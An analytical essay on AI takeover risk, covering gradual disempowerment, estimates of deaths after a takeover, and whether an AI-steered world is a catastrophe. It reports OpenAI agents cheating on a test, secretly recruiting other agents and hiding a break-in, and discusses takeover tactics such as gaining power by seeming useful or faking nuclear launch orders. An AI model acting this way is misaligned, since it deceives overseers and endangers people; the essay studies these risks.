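People might still own nearly everything on paper. Wiblin objected to Duvenaud that if humans own all the AI systems, the profits go to humans, who end up richer and more powerful than ever. Duvenaud replied that the English aristocracy owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth. Kings who once had absolute power became figureheads. He imagines a small group of humans who legally own a machine economy hundreds or thousands of times bigger than today's but neither run nor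 understand it. He doubts that others would respect their property rights indefinitely. He admits that this is one of the "fuzzier parts" of his story and that people might keep collecting a small rent forever.

Generals and police chiefs might still give the orders, but if AI systems do the planning, operate the drones and decide what commanders see, those orders show who is in control only when they conflict with the systems' goals. Human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A ruler whose soldiers were machines wouldn't have to worry about such a refusal, but if the machines didn't obey the ruler, no human would command them.

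Elections could continue too. *Policy myopia* imagines a future in which citizens vote as usual and their representatives ratify what algorithms recommend. Duvenaud expects every party to promise human oversight but fail to deliver it, because any government that tried would fall behind its competitors. Voters might still decide some real questions, such as how to divide public payments or what to build in their town, but have no say in how fast the machine economy grows or what it is for.

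Duvenaud thinks the early years of an AI-steered world could be very pleasant. Most goods and services would become much cheaper, and people without jobs might live in luxury apartments on investment income or government payments. He expects trouble later, when the machine economy has doubled so many times that land or energy becomes scarce. A family's acre of land could by then support millions of digital minds, and whoever made the decisions might consider the family selfish for keeping it. People would also have to compete for public money, and Duvenaud compares them to baby birds cheeping for food, since whatever one gets is unavailable to the others.

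### What would make it permanent

Such a world could still be temporary. Sienicki and Sienicki call disempowerment permanent only if humans have lost influence and have no realistic way to restore it. People have influence in this sense if they can, through suitable institutions, shape important objectives, challenge decisions and change the rules under which AI operates, even if they don't supervise every machine.

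Two quantities distinguish the two conditions. The first is people's effective influence at a given time, rated from 0 to 1. The second is the probability that, given some hazardous process, people keep their influence or eventually regain it. The two can differ widely. People under military occupation may have almost no influence but a good chance of regaining it. A prosperous democracy may still have plenty of influence while it gets rid of the staff, skills and legal powers it would need to change course later.

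Several conditions could prevent people from regaining control. AI systems might control all effective force, so that no revolt could succeed. Food, power and medicine might depend on systems that nobody could replace, so that switching them off would kill millions. AI systems might run every means of communication, leaving people unable to organize. Or people might stop wanting to change anything, which would be hard to distinguish from contentment. Even a long period without recovery wouldn't prove that recovery was impossible, so Sienicki and Sienicki ask for evidence about why people would remain unable to restore their control.

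They also show why a risk estimate that includes only disasters is too low. The total probability of an existential outcome has two parts:

P(existential outcome) = P(existential outcome with a civilization-scale catastrophe) + P(existential outcome without one)

Gradual disempowerment can fall under the second part, since people could permanently lose their influence without war, plague or collapse. Anyone who leaves that part out is assuming its probability is zero.

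### Objections to the gradual route

If AI advisers were loyal and extremely capable, people could use them to understand what was happening and defend their interests. A voter might have a better political strategist than any senator has today. Kulveit and colleagues accept part of this argument and list AI delegates that represent people's interests as a possible remedy.

Duvenaud replies that even a perfectly loyal adviser can't remove competition. It can tell a company's owner that replacing the staff will eventually leave everyone worse off, but an owner who keeps the staff will still lose business to one who replaces them. Governments face the same pressure. People also need something to bargain with before an adviser can help them bargain, and people whom nobody needs would have very little. This reply is convincing so long as companies and countries can't agree to hold back together.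 Good advisers might help them reach such an agreement, but would be most useful early on, before people lose their leverage. Duvenaud himself wants better forecasting and coordination in place by then.

In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), a response to the paper, the economist Tyler Cowen doubted that AI systems in different countries and companies would ever act together against humans. He expected ownership to be spread widely and checks and balances to continue. His first point is a good objection to a conspiracy of machines, but the gradual route doesn't require one, since workers can lose their jobs to many competing companies that have no common plan. His point about ownership is stronger, since Duvenaud concedes that he can't show people would lose their property.

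Cowen also asked when humans were ever in control. No one planned the Industrial Revolution, and most people who have ever lived had no say in how they were governed. But control comes in degrees, and people have been able to strike, rebel, vote and refuse to fight. They would miss those powers even if nobody has ever steered civilization as a whole.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for their shared assumption that AI will keep progressing without interruption. Nothing has interrupted that progress so far, but governments could. The argument would then apply only to what AI could already do.

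Duvenaud told Wiblin that he puts the probability of doom by 2100 at 70–80%. By doom he means a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, whether or not people are still alive. The estimate covers both gradual disempowerment and sudden routes to doom, although Wiblin had asked him to separate them. He thinks the most likely future is a mixture in which people gradually lose some influence before alignment fails or a faster takeover happens. His estimate depends heavily on his values, and he said it would be only 5% or 10% if he thought a future of competing, flourishing machines was good in itself. He describes himself as an amateur in the social sciences and hopes that historians and economists will do the analysis better.

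### The evidence so far

The International AI Safety Report 2026, led by Yoshua Bengio and published in February, concluded that AI systems were not yet capable of causing a loss of control, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. OpenAI's agents later showed some of those abilities in the Hugging Face break-in. According to CBS News, one agent that was trying to cheat on a test set up a message board without the staff's knowledge to recruit others. The company has since disclosed more than a dozen similar incidents. But the agents didn't keep any power once people had found them.

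There is less evidence about the slower routes. The largest relevant measurement comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. The study looked for conversations that might give users false beliefs, replace users' moral judgments with the AI's, or lead users to act against their own values. Both lead authors worked at Anthropic at the time, and Duvenaud is a co-author.

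Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. An example is Claude confirming someone's delusion about a government plot. At 100 million conversations a day, a volume the researchers consider conservative for a large chatbot, that rate would mean about 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle but under 1% of those about software. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written for them and then regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me."

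The researchers also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe cases became more common over that period, and users gave them a thumbs-up more often than other conversations. Training AI on such ratings could therefore reward the behavior. However, people who leave ratings aren't typical users, and who leaves them may have changed during the year, so the researchers can't say what caused the increase.

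The study measures something different from the loss of influence that would produce an AI-steered world. Its classifiers read one conversation at a time, so they usually can't tell what a user did next. An early filter removed purely technical uses, and the data came only from consumer accounts, so a company that handed all its purchasing to AI agents wouldn't show up. Most importantly, the study counts people as empowered if they see their situation accurately and act on their own values, even if they can't change the world around them. Someone in an AI-steered world could easily meet that definition, since they might know exactly who was in charge and disapprove, but be unable to do anything about it.

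Nobody has a good measure of that wider loss yet. Duvenaud said in 2025 that his co-author Deger Turan, who runs the forecasting site Metaculus, was working with others on a Gradual Disempowerment Index. He thought it would be very hard to build because its designers would have to define what a whole group of people wants and then estimate what would have happened if the group had wanted something else.

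## How many people would die if AI systems took over

The more people would survive an AI takeover, the more it matters whether we define catastrophe by takeover or by extinction. Few researchers have explained how they estimated the death toll. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research did in September 2025. He guessed that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, about half of the people now alive would die, and that the chance of human extinction would be about 25%.

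Greenblatt called his post "pretty low-effort notes" on a very speculative topic. It is useful mainly because it splits the estimate into parts, so readers can see which guesses matter and replace them with their own. The figure of one half is an average over very different outcomes, ranging from hardly anyone dying to everyone dying.

### Three causes of death

Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill people for three main reasons:

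- **Killing for power.** AI systems might kill people to win or keep power, including in failed attempts along the way.
- **Industrial expansion.** Once in charge, AI systems might build so much industry so quickly that they boil the oceans or take the biosphere apart for materials. People would die as a side effect.
- **A wish to harm people.** Training data is full of humans, so AI systems might acquire odd preferences about us. An AI system might rewire everyone's brain to approve of it, for example, which Greenblatt counts as killing them.

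He thinks a wish to harm people is unlikely, because an AI system that thought its values over would probably settle on something less specific than doing strange things to the humans who happen to be alive. His guesses for the three causes, all assuming a takeover, are:

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die; about 30% die on average | 15% |
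| A wish to harm people | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
| Killing for power | About 25% of people die on average, if industrial expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5%, on the same condition |

The extinction figures add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. Strictly, the total should be a little lower, since the 5% applies only to the 85% of cases in which industrial expansion doesn't wipe people out, but the guesses are too rough for this to matter. In the 75% of cases without extinction, he estimates that about 35% of people die. The expected fatalities are therefore:

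(25% × 100%) + (75% × 35%) ≈ 51%

Greenblatt doesn't explain the 35%, but we can roughly reproduce it from his other figures. If we leave out extinction, AI systems would kill about 16% of people through industrial expansion, about 21% for power, and perhaps 3% out of a wish to harm people. If these risks are independent, a person's chance of surviving all three is 0.84 × 0.79 × 0.97, or 64%, so about 36% would die.

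Greenblatt has since said that he imagined most of the deaths happening within a few years of the takeover, though extinction could take much longer.

### What it would cost to spare people

Industrial expansion accounts for more than half of the extinction risk Greenblatt estimates. He thinks it would kill everyone if AI systems had no reason to keep people alive. But even a weak reason would be enough, because keeping people alive would take so few resources.

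Keeping people alive would mainly delay AI systems, which would have to pause while they moved people into shelters, or hold off on the most destructive construction until people were safe. Greenblatt thinks the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. During that time, the expansion of the universe would carry some distant galaxies permanently out of reach, but the loss would probably be well under a billionth of everything AI systems could eventually use. Keeping the Earth livable would take more resources than sheltering people, but probably still less than a billionth of the total. Keeping people only as uploads might take a trillionth.

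Paul Christiano had reached a similar figure two years earlier, in a comment on Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* He guessed that killing humans would give an AI system between a billionth and a trillionth more resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano pointed out that people would gladly spend far more than that on goals such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they're fairly sure don't exist.

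Eliezer Yudkowsky agrees that superintelligent systems would have to give up very little to spare us. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, he imagines them surrounding the Sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap for sunlight to reach the Earth would reduce their energy by about 0.45 billionths, but the small size of the sacrifice matters only if they want to spare us at least a little. Bernard Arnault, who runs the luxury goods company LVMH, could give you $77 of his $170 billion, which is the same fraction of his wealth, and he won't.

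Greenblatt thinks there is about an 85% chance that AI systems would have at least a small motive to keep people alive. They might care about us a little, or someone else, such as aliens they meet later, might offer them something in return for sparing us. He also includes "acausal trade," in which parties who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return. For example, a civilization that had kept control of its own AI might reward AI systems that spared their makers elsewhere. The ideas about trade are even more speculative than the rest of the estimate, yet Greenblatt relies on them heavily. When a commenter asked how much of his optimism came from trade, he guessed 60%, with the other 40% from AI systems that care about us.

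Greenblatt sees about a 20% chance that a small motive would fail to save people, for any of these reasons:

- The AI systems might be impatient. A month's delay is a tiny loss to a system that cares equally about the distant future, but a large one to a system that wants results now. Greenblatt notes that impatient systems would also have less reason to take over and would be more willing to accept deals from humans.
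- Several AI systems might be racing each other. A system that stopped to protect people could fall behind its rivals and lose a large share of the resources, even if the delay cost the group as a whole almost nothing.
- The AI systems might never get around to it. People and organizations are bad at acting on tiny priorities that have nothing to do with their main work, and AI systems could be too.

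Multiplying 85% by 80% gives roughly a 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. Greenblatt is then slightly more optimistic, because there is perhaps a 30% chance that AI systems would care much more than this, and because some might not want to expand quickly. The resulting estimate is a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of people.

A small motive to spare people would do much less to stop AI systems from killing to gain power. If the systems could win only by killing people, sparing them could mean giving up everything the systems hoped to gain.

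### Whether AI systems would care at all

Soares and Yudkowsky expect a much higher death toll because they doubt that AI systems would care about us in a way that helps. In his post, Soares points out that horses still exist in the age of the car only because some people enjoy having them around. An AI system that enjoyed having humans around would spare us too, but Soares thinks that making an AI system care even slightly is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

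In the *Transcript* of a question-and-answer session with the podcast *Bankless*, Yudkowsky accepts that an AI system would need to care about people only a tiny amount to spare us. But he thinks a system that cares about people a little needs the same complicated idea of what they want as one that cares only about people. He compares this to a computer that runs Windows 11 for a tiny fraction of the time, which still needs someone to write the whole program.

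The comparison is good if someone has to build the caring on purpose, but Christiano thinks caring could also arise by accident. He told Soares that sparing people would take so little that even a slight preference for or against our survival would outweigh it, so Soares had to show that AI systems would have no such preference. Christiano couldn't see how anyone could be confident of that, because AI systems form their preferences in messy ways and would have interacted a great deal with the civilization that made them. He could see someone lowering the chance of slight care to 50%, but not to 10%.

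In the discussion of another post by Soares, *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano argued that humans care a little about what weaker creatures want, even those with no power. Yudkowsky had listed about ten accidents of human history that made us kind, such as the need to trade favors, and concluded that AI would be very unlikely to turn out the same way. Christiano thought instead that if kindness has so many separate sources, other minds probably have some sources of their own. Developers train AI systems to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward the systems for treating people well.

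Several participants disagreed with him:

- One said that humans are a poor example. This person would spend a large fraction of their own resources to end factory farming, but wouldn't mind a future with no chickens in it.
- Another thought that kindness would disappear once an AI system had examined its values carefully, because it would see no reason to favor the minds that happen to exist over better ones that it could create. Christiano doubted that humans would give up 99% of their kindness toward existing creatures if they had time to reflect.
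- A third asked why an AI system with a trillionth part of kindness wouldn't also have a trillionth part of cruelty, such as a taste for watching its enemies suffer. Christiano accepted that AI systems might want things that were bad for us. He was arguing only against the claim that they would be indifferent.

Yudkowsky and Soares gave a fuller answer in 2025 in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that most ways of caring slightly about people would still turn out badly. An AI system might grant every human wish without safeguards, until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might give all animals almost the same weight as people and build a paradise for nematodes. Or it might alter humans to suit its other preferences, much as a person who loves nature might still remove the parasites that eat their hosts alive.

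Christiano had already answered a version of this argument. He argued that someone who wants to help a creature and finds that it hates the plan will normally try something else. Respecting what people want therefore doesn't require a perfect theory of human values, at least if the aim is only to avoid doing something they consider as bad as death. His answer seems right about killing, because almost everyone objects to it and an AI system would easily find that out. It is less reassuring about the wish-granting case, in which people get what they ask for and ruin themselves.

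Some of the disagreement is about which outcomes count as death, so people can agree about what would happen and still give different death tolls. Soares told Christiano that he thought it moderately likely that an AI system would care a tiny bit about something like humans, but he expected such a system to build its own improved version of humanity, which he counted as killing us. He also found it plausible that an AI system would store our brain states and sell them to aliens. After the longer exchange, he came to think it somewhat more likely that AI systems would keep existing humans and warp them rather than kill them.

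The 2024 post *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* described this debate as unresolved, and Greenblatt's estimate didn't settle it. A commenter on the Redwood Research post accepted the structure of his argument but gave no more than a 10–15% chance that AI systems would care even a little. The commenter put about 1% on preferences from training, because developers who could instill real care for humans would probably also have prevented the takeover. The commenter put another 1% on acausal trade with humans elsewhere and 5–10% on aliens wanting us alive.

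If we replace the 85% in Greenblatt's calculation with that 10–15% and keep his other guesses, the chance that industrial expansion kills most people rises from about 25% to around 90%. No other number in his estimate affects the result nearly as much.

Another commenter, on the LessWrong version of the Redwood Research post, questioned whether an AI system that cared slightly about humans would set aside even a small share of its resources for them. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents spends their whole fruit budget on peaches, rather than 1% of it on apples. A billionth of the reachable universe could still be a whole galaxy, and an AI system might always prefer to do something else with it.

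Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an agent will give up a small share of its resources however much it has. He said that even people who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy. People care in this way, so it is possible, but the commenter thought it was a human quirk that a superintelligent system was unlikely to share. Greenblatt's 85% therefore depends on how likely AI systems are to care in this particular way, unless someone else gives them something in return for sparing us.

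### Whether killing people would help AI systems win

Even AI systems that mildly preferred to keep people alive might kill them while fighting each other. Christiano thought conflict among powerful AI systems was the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover. Growing a few days faster gains almost nothing for AI systems as a group, but it could decide which of them wins a war, so a system at war might seize whatever people need to live.

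He also thought that weaker AI systems would be more likely to kill people than stronger ones. A weak system might carry out threats to make people back down, or might be unable to make them harmless without killing them. A very powerful one could guard against human resistance using less than a trillionth of its resources. Unless AI systems took over while they were still fairly weak, this undercuts Soares's argument that they would kill us to stop us from building a rival superintelligence.

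Greenblatt bases his figure for AI systems killing people to gain power partly on human coups, which usually kill a small share of a country's population. Commenters objected that coup leaders need people to rule over and want to avoid foreign sanctions, while AI systems with enough robots would need neither subjects nor trade. That makes coups a weak guide to what AI systems would want. But Greenblatt also makes a tactical argument that doesn't depend on coups. In the *AI 2027* scenario, AI systems gain power by being useful. Mass killing before they had control would only have provoked a stronger response, and they couldn't kill everyone safely until they had already taken over.

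One commenter thought that AI systems might start a nuclear war, perhaps by faking launch orders, and then rebuild with robots. This would be especially tempting if several AI systems each feared that another would strike first. Greenblatt answered that a large nuclear exchange would probably kill less than a quarter of humanity. The commenter checked with an AI model, got a similar estimate, and accepted that his information was out of date. Such a war could still kill up to two billion people, and an AI system that started one might go on to kill more.

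### Few deaths or nearly everyone

John Clark Levin, who responded to Greenblatt on LessWrong in 2026, expects either relatively few deaths or outright extinction, with little in between. Levin's overall estimate, which doesn't assume a takeover, is:

- a 63% chance that superintelligent AI kills less than 1% of people
- an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%
- a 29% chance that it kills everyone, or leaves a tiny fraction alive in something like a zoo.

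Given a takeover, Levin puts expected fatalities at about 89%.

Greenblatt's middle outcomes require AI systems that care enough to disarm humanity without killing it, but not enough to mind killing billions of people through industrial expansion. Levin thinks this combination is improbable, partly because people would fight back. In this argument, people who saw the oceans starting to boil would resist desperately, and either they would win or the AI systems would exterminate them to remove the threat. The objection is good if people remain organized and armed while their habitat disappears, but weaker if AI systems have already made resistance impossible, as Greenblatt assumes when he writes of "effectively all power."

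Levin also argues that societies hold up under attack until their defenses fail, and then collapse quickly. Hospitals keep deaths low in a pandemic until they run out of beds. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until the enemy defeats it. If AI systems overwhelmed the armies, hospitals, power grids and factories that keep us alive, little would be left to stop the killing.

A comparison with plane crashes supports the same conclusion. Most airliner accidents kill nobody, and about half of those that kill anyone kill everyone on board, because few crashes are just violent enough to kill half the passengers. But everyone on a plane goes through the same crash, while eight billion people live in very different places, so a disaster could kill many of them and spare the rest. The Black Death killed between a third and a half of Europe's population and then subsided. This precedent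 isn't conclusive either, because a hostile AI system could adapt its plans to kill the survivors, which a plague can't do.

Finally, Levin doubts that AI systems would calculate what they would lose by sparing us as coolly as Greenblatt imagines. Levin says that when today's models defy people, they are usually hallucinating or have slipped into a psychotic or malicious persona. A superintelligent system could lapse similarly and kill everyone, even if doing so greatly harmed itself. But some recent incidents fit this description poorly. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face worked together and tried to hide what they had done, which looks more like single-minded pursuit of a goal than madness.

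Levin doesn't show how the 89% follows from the other figures. It comes out exactly if we treat every case with more than 1% of people dead as a takeover, treat the rest as no takeover, and assume that half of the people die in the middle group:

(29% + 4%) ÷ 37% ≈ 89%

If that is how Levin reached it, the figure leaves out takeovers that kill almost nobody, where a definition based on control differs most from one based on extinction. Suppose that in 10 of Levin's 63 percentage points, AI systems took over and killed almost nobody. Expected fatalities given a takeover would then fall to about 70%. So part of the gap between Levin and Greenblatt may come from what they count as a takeover.

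### What could change these estimates

All of these numbers are judgments, because no one has observed an AI takeover or a set of similar events from which to calculate a rate. Greenblatt's figures have changed a good deal without any new measurements. In an early comment on Soares's post, he gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and he later cut this to about 20%. After reading the replies to his 2025 post, he raised the chance that industrial expansion kills most people from 25% to perhaps 35%, and the chance that it causes something like extinction from 15% to perhaps 25%.

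He didn't recalculate his totals, but if his other guesses stay the same, the chance of extinction after a takeover rises to roughly a third, and expected fatalities to nearly 60%. He attributed a good part of the change to uncertainty about what counts as extinction, though he also said that counting uploading without informed consent as death made no big difference to his numbers.

The most useful evidence would show whether AI systems care for people when they have nothing to gain from it. Ordinary good behavior isn't enough to show this, because developers reward it. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that a system could act nicely 95% of the time for many reasons that wouldn't protect anyone once it could reshape the world. Researchers would learn more by finding out why a model treats people well, and whether it still does so after long reflection on its values or when it believes nobody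 can correct it. Such experiments couldn't reproduce the situation of a system that really holds all the power, but consistent indifference or cruelty in them would be a good reason to lower Greenblatt's 85%.

The estimates should also change as we learn how a takeover would probably happen. If AI systems try to seize power while people can still shut them down, or while several systems are competing, more people will probably die in the fighting. One system with an overwhelming lead would have less need to kill anyone, so whether people survived would depend mostly on its goals. Better robots could increase the number of deaths, since AI systems that can run their own power stations and chip factories have no practical need for human workers.

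None of these estimates covers gradual disempowerment, in which people could die without any violent conflict if the land and energy they need to survive went to the machine economy.

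## Whether an AI-steered world is a catastrophe if people survive

Greenblatt guesses that about half of humanity would survive an AI takeover. If so, calling the outcome "doom" requires a judgment about what survivors and later generations would lose. The definition of an AI-steered world describes only who makes the decisions. Greaves points out that people base descriptive definitions like this on their own beliefs about what is valuable and what is likely to happen. Someone with different beliefs may accept the description without thinking the outcome is terrible.

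The definition is hardest to defend when the takeover is mild. Suppose AI systems with the wrong aims take over without killing anyone and leave the Earth to humans, who live long, comfortable lives and run their own towns and countries. The AI systems decide everything beyond the Earth, including what happens to the other planets and the stars, and humans can never change this.

### Carlsmith's final premise

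Most arguments about AI takeover assume that the result would be terrible. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made this a separate premise with its own probability. Joseph Carlsmith, who was then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy, divided the argument into six claims about the years up to 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier claims are true:

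- People will be able to build AI systems that make plans, understand power and outperform the best humans at important tasks (65%).
- They will have strong incentives to do so (80%).
- It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
- Some of these systems will seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
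- The problem will grow until nearly all humans are permanently disempowered (40%).
- This disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

Multiplying the probabilities of these premises gives about 5%, though Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022. He admits he hasn't thought much about the last premise, that disempowerment would be catastrophic. It has little effect on the product, which would be 5.4% without it. Someone who kept his other estimates but gave this premise a probability of only 50% would get 2.7%.

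Carlsmith's 95% also covers takeovers that kill everyone, so it isn't quite an estimate for takeovers that people survive. But if a quarter of takeovers ended in extinction and all of those were catastrophes, his figure would still imply about a 93% chance of catastrophe when people survive.

Disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe if the AI systems then built a bad or worthless future. Carlsmith expects such a future mainly because intelligence doesn't give a system good aims. If you program a system to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't make it realize that it should be winning, or reducing poverty, even once it knows what people mean by "good."

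Carlsmith takes some other grounds for optimism more seriously. Intelligent agents might all learn to cooperate because cooperation benefits them. He finds this harder to evaluate, but notes that intelligent humans have committed plenty of atrocities, and that AI systems much more powerful than us might gain nothing by being nice. The systems could also be conscious and happy, or share some of our values. He mentions these possibilities without pursuing them, so his 95% estimate is a first impression of a difficult question.

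Carlsmith's premise applies only to disempowerment that people didn't intend. He doesn't think humans have a deep right to rule over the AI systems they build. Some of these systems may be moral patients, meaning beings whose welfare matters for its own sake, and they may have a just claim to political rights. Sharing power with them could be right, but he wants people to choose it knowing what they are doing and why. A gradual handover could also fail to meet this condition if people never chose the world they ended up in.

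### The example under four definitions

Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe by extinction, by the value an event actually destroys, by the expected value it destroys, or by the potential it destroys. Whether an AI-steered world in which people live well on Earth is a catastrophe depends on which definition is used.

| Approach | If AI systems create little of value beyond Earth | If they create a great deal |
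|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Not a catastrophe | Not a catastrophe |
| Actual value | Catastrophe | Not a catastrophe |
| Expected value | Catastrophe, unless a good outcome looked likely at the time of the takeover | The same |
| Potential, meaning the best future still possible | Not a catastrophe | Not a catastrophe |

The extinction approach is simple, because everyone is alive.

Greaves measures losses against a world in which humanity immediately but painlessly dies out. On a scale where that world is worth 0 and the future under human control is worth 100, a good life for everyone on Earth might be worth 1, because the Earth is a tiny part of the reachable universe. If the AI systems allow people that life but create nothing of value elsewhere, the takeover destroys 99% of the future's value. Greaves suggests that a catastrophe might require a loss of 90%, though she thinks 50% would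 also be reasonable, and this loss exceeds both. If the AI systems also fill space with flourishing beings worth another 80, the loss is only 19%, so the takeover isn't an existential catastrophe by either threshold.

People on Earth couldn't know for a very long time which of these had happened. But the expected-value approach, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord also use, requires only the probabilities that the evidence supports at the time. If there is a 10% chance that the AI systems create the 80, and they otherwise create nothing, the future after the takeover is worth 1 + (10% × 80) = 9. The expected loss is 91%, so the takeover is a catastrophe. The chance of the good outcome would have to be above about 61% to keep the expected loss below 50%. If the AI systems later turn out to be generous, Greaves would allow us to say that the catastrophe was followed by an "existential eucatastrophe,"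 an equally large piece of good fortune.

Greaves prefers a version of this approach, in which an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the permanent loss of a large fraction of humanity's expected value. Using the example of a secretly permanent dictatorship, Greaves argues that we should ask what an event would cause, rather than how much more pessimistic we would be after hearing of it. Similarly, suppose people on Earth believe for a century that the AI systems will eventually share the stars, and then learn that the systems never will. By Greaves's test, the catastrophe happened a century before this discovery, which ended people's hopes but didn't cause the loss.

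The fourth approach depends on what "potential" means. If it means the best future that is still possible, our potential survives the takeover, since the AI systems could in principle hand the stars over to us tomorrow. Carlsmith notes that a wonderful future is "open" to such systems only in the sense that jumping out of a window is open to him. Greaves rejects this meaning because, under it, even a 1% chance of escaping a world dictatorship would preserve our potential.

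Potential could instead mean how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could. Whether an AI-steered world has lost potential then depends on who counts as humanity. If only people count, those confined to Earth have lost most of their potential, because they could never settle the stars however well they behaved. If AI systems count too, as they could under Greaves's broad reading of "humanity", no potential has been lost, because humanity acting as well as it could would include the AI systems doing so. Greaves also considers this meaning unhelpful, since many of the disasters people worry about are disasters because nobody expects those in charge to behave well. She concludes that the only useful meaning of "potential" is expected value.

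Whether our example meets the two tests based on value depends on what the AI systems would do with the universe. Sienicki and Sienicki count permanent disempowerment as an existential outcome even if people survive and prosper, so our example qualifies regardless of what the systems would do.

If AIs controlled the stars and people remained on Earth, those people might not think of themselves as disempowered. Nobody governs the stars today, so they could have as much power over their surroundings as we do now. But their descendants would miss out on power they would otherwise have gained, and how much this matters depends on how much we care about the distant future. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, treats the meaning of AI empowerment and human disempowerment as a question to settle before estimating how likely a takeover is.

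### Whether there is a future, or how good it is

Greaves's definition of extinction excludes a world in which AI systems replace us and flourish. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organization Forethought, distinguishes human extinction, which leaves no members of the human lineage (including uploads and any species descended from us), from total extinction, which leaves no intelligent life that originated on Earth. AI systems that killed everyone and then spread through the galaxy would cause only human extinction, assuming they count as intelligent life.

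In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill writes that AI systems that disempowered or even killed humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilization. In the long term, preventing a takeover would therefore mostly affect who runs the future and how good it is, rather than whether civilization continues. The same is true of most AI safety work, even when its purpose is to stop AI systems from killing everyone.

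Some people concentrate on extinction because they think we can influence whether civilization exists in a million years but not whether it is any good. MacAskill thinks they can't use this argument to support work against AI takeover. To call a takeover bad in the long run, they have to judge that an AI civilization would be worse than a human one. If they can make that judgment, he sees no strong reason why they couldn't also judge whether the future would be better under American or Chinese dominance. (None of this affects the short-term case for preventing a takeover, which could kill billions of people.)

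Even if a disaster that didn't involve AI killed everyone, another civilization might take our place. If humans died out and most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually rebuild civilization. He also puts the chance that aliens will settle our part of the universe at around 50%. If both chances were 50% and independent, there would be a 25% chance that no civilization replaced ours. If the replacements were as good as us, preventing our extinction would then be worth about 75% less than if nothing could replace us.

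In Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill does count humanity as failing to survive if a "valueless" superintelligence disempowers us, even if it leaves us alive. But calling the superintelligence valueless assumes an answer to the question that Carlsmith left open. A civilization of AI systems that weren't conscious, and created nothing that was, might be enormous and contain nobody who could enjoy it. But if the systems were conscious and lived well, MacAskill's reason for treating their takeover like extinction would no longer apply.

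### Would AI successors be so bad?

Some people would welcome a future that belonged to AI. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* describes an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor," an AI so impressive that we would want it to take our place. The former congressman Brad Carson faced a hostile audience there when he argued that AI should be a tool for human flourishing.

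One argument for successors is that humans are too fragile to last. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks down what various speakers believe about AI risk, summarizes it this way: natural catastrophes and short-term thinking threaten biological humans, who are also badly suited to interstellar travel, so machines can carry life and our legacy beyond the Earth even if we die. This is a good reason to send AI systems into space, but it doesn't explain why they should decide by themselves what to do there, particularly in our example, where humans are still alive and could be consulted.

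Greaves's impartial argument is stronger. She thinks humans are special because of our intelligence and our high capacity for well-being, and that any successor with both could matter as much as we do. Even AI systems that felt nothing might not be a disaster if they created large numbers of other beings who lived well.

*Why I am not a successionist* rejects this way of comparing futures. Its author would prefer our own descendants to spread through space, even if that meant slower expansion and less total well-being in the universe. The essay compares our evolution from chimps with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat. The llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimps, and take over the planet. An impartial observer might approve, but the chimps have a reason to object that doesn't depend on whether the llamas are nicer.

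People who hold either of these views can object to most AI takeovers. Those who want a worthy successor want one with admirable qualities, and a takeover would give the future to whichever systems won, whether or not they had those qualities. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues for AI rule in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* but says it would be extremely bad to give misaligned AI control of the world. Before people handed over most important decisions, the blogger would want strong evidence that the AI systems weren't scheming, and proof that they were skilled at philosophy, were willing to change their values for good reasons, and had made good decisions on less important matters.

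With those conditions in place, Bentham's Bulldog proposes something close to our example. Humans would keep the solar system and a large share of resources, while AI systems used the rest of the universe for whatever turned out to be morally best. Most people care much more about what happens near Earth than far away, so both sides could get nearly everything they wanted.

Under this proposal, AI systems would pursue the moral truth wherever it led, and they might not robustly pursue human interests. The definition of an AI-steered world could therefore count as doom a future that some thoughtful people consider the best available. Carlsmith's premise does not cover that future, because people would have chosen it.

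### Would humans do any better?

Bentham's Bulldog expects humans to waste most of the universe. Nearly every past society tolerated slavery, torture, oppression or unnecessary war, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to make no terrible moral mistakes. Most conscious beings in the future may be digital minds, and people might neglect or abuse them on an enormous scale. The blogger guesses that a future guided by a compromise between reasonable moral views would achieve less than a tenth of the value of the best possible future, and that a future in which nobody deliberately aims at what is good would achieve less than a tenth of that, or under 1% of the best possible value.

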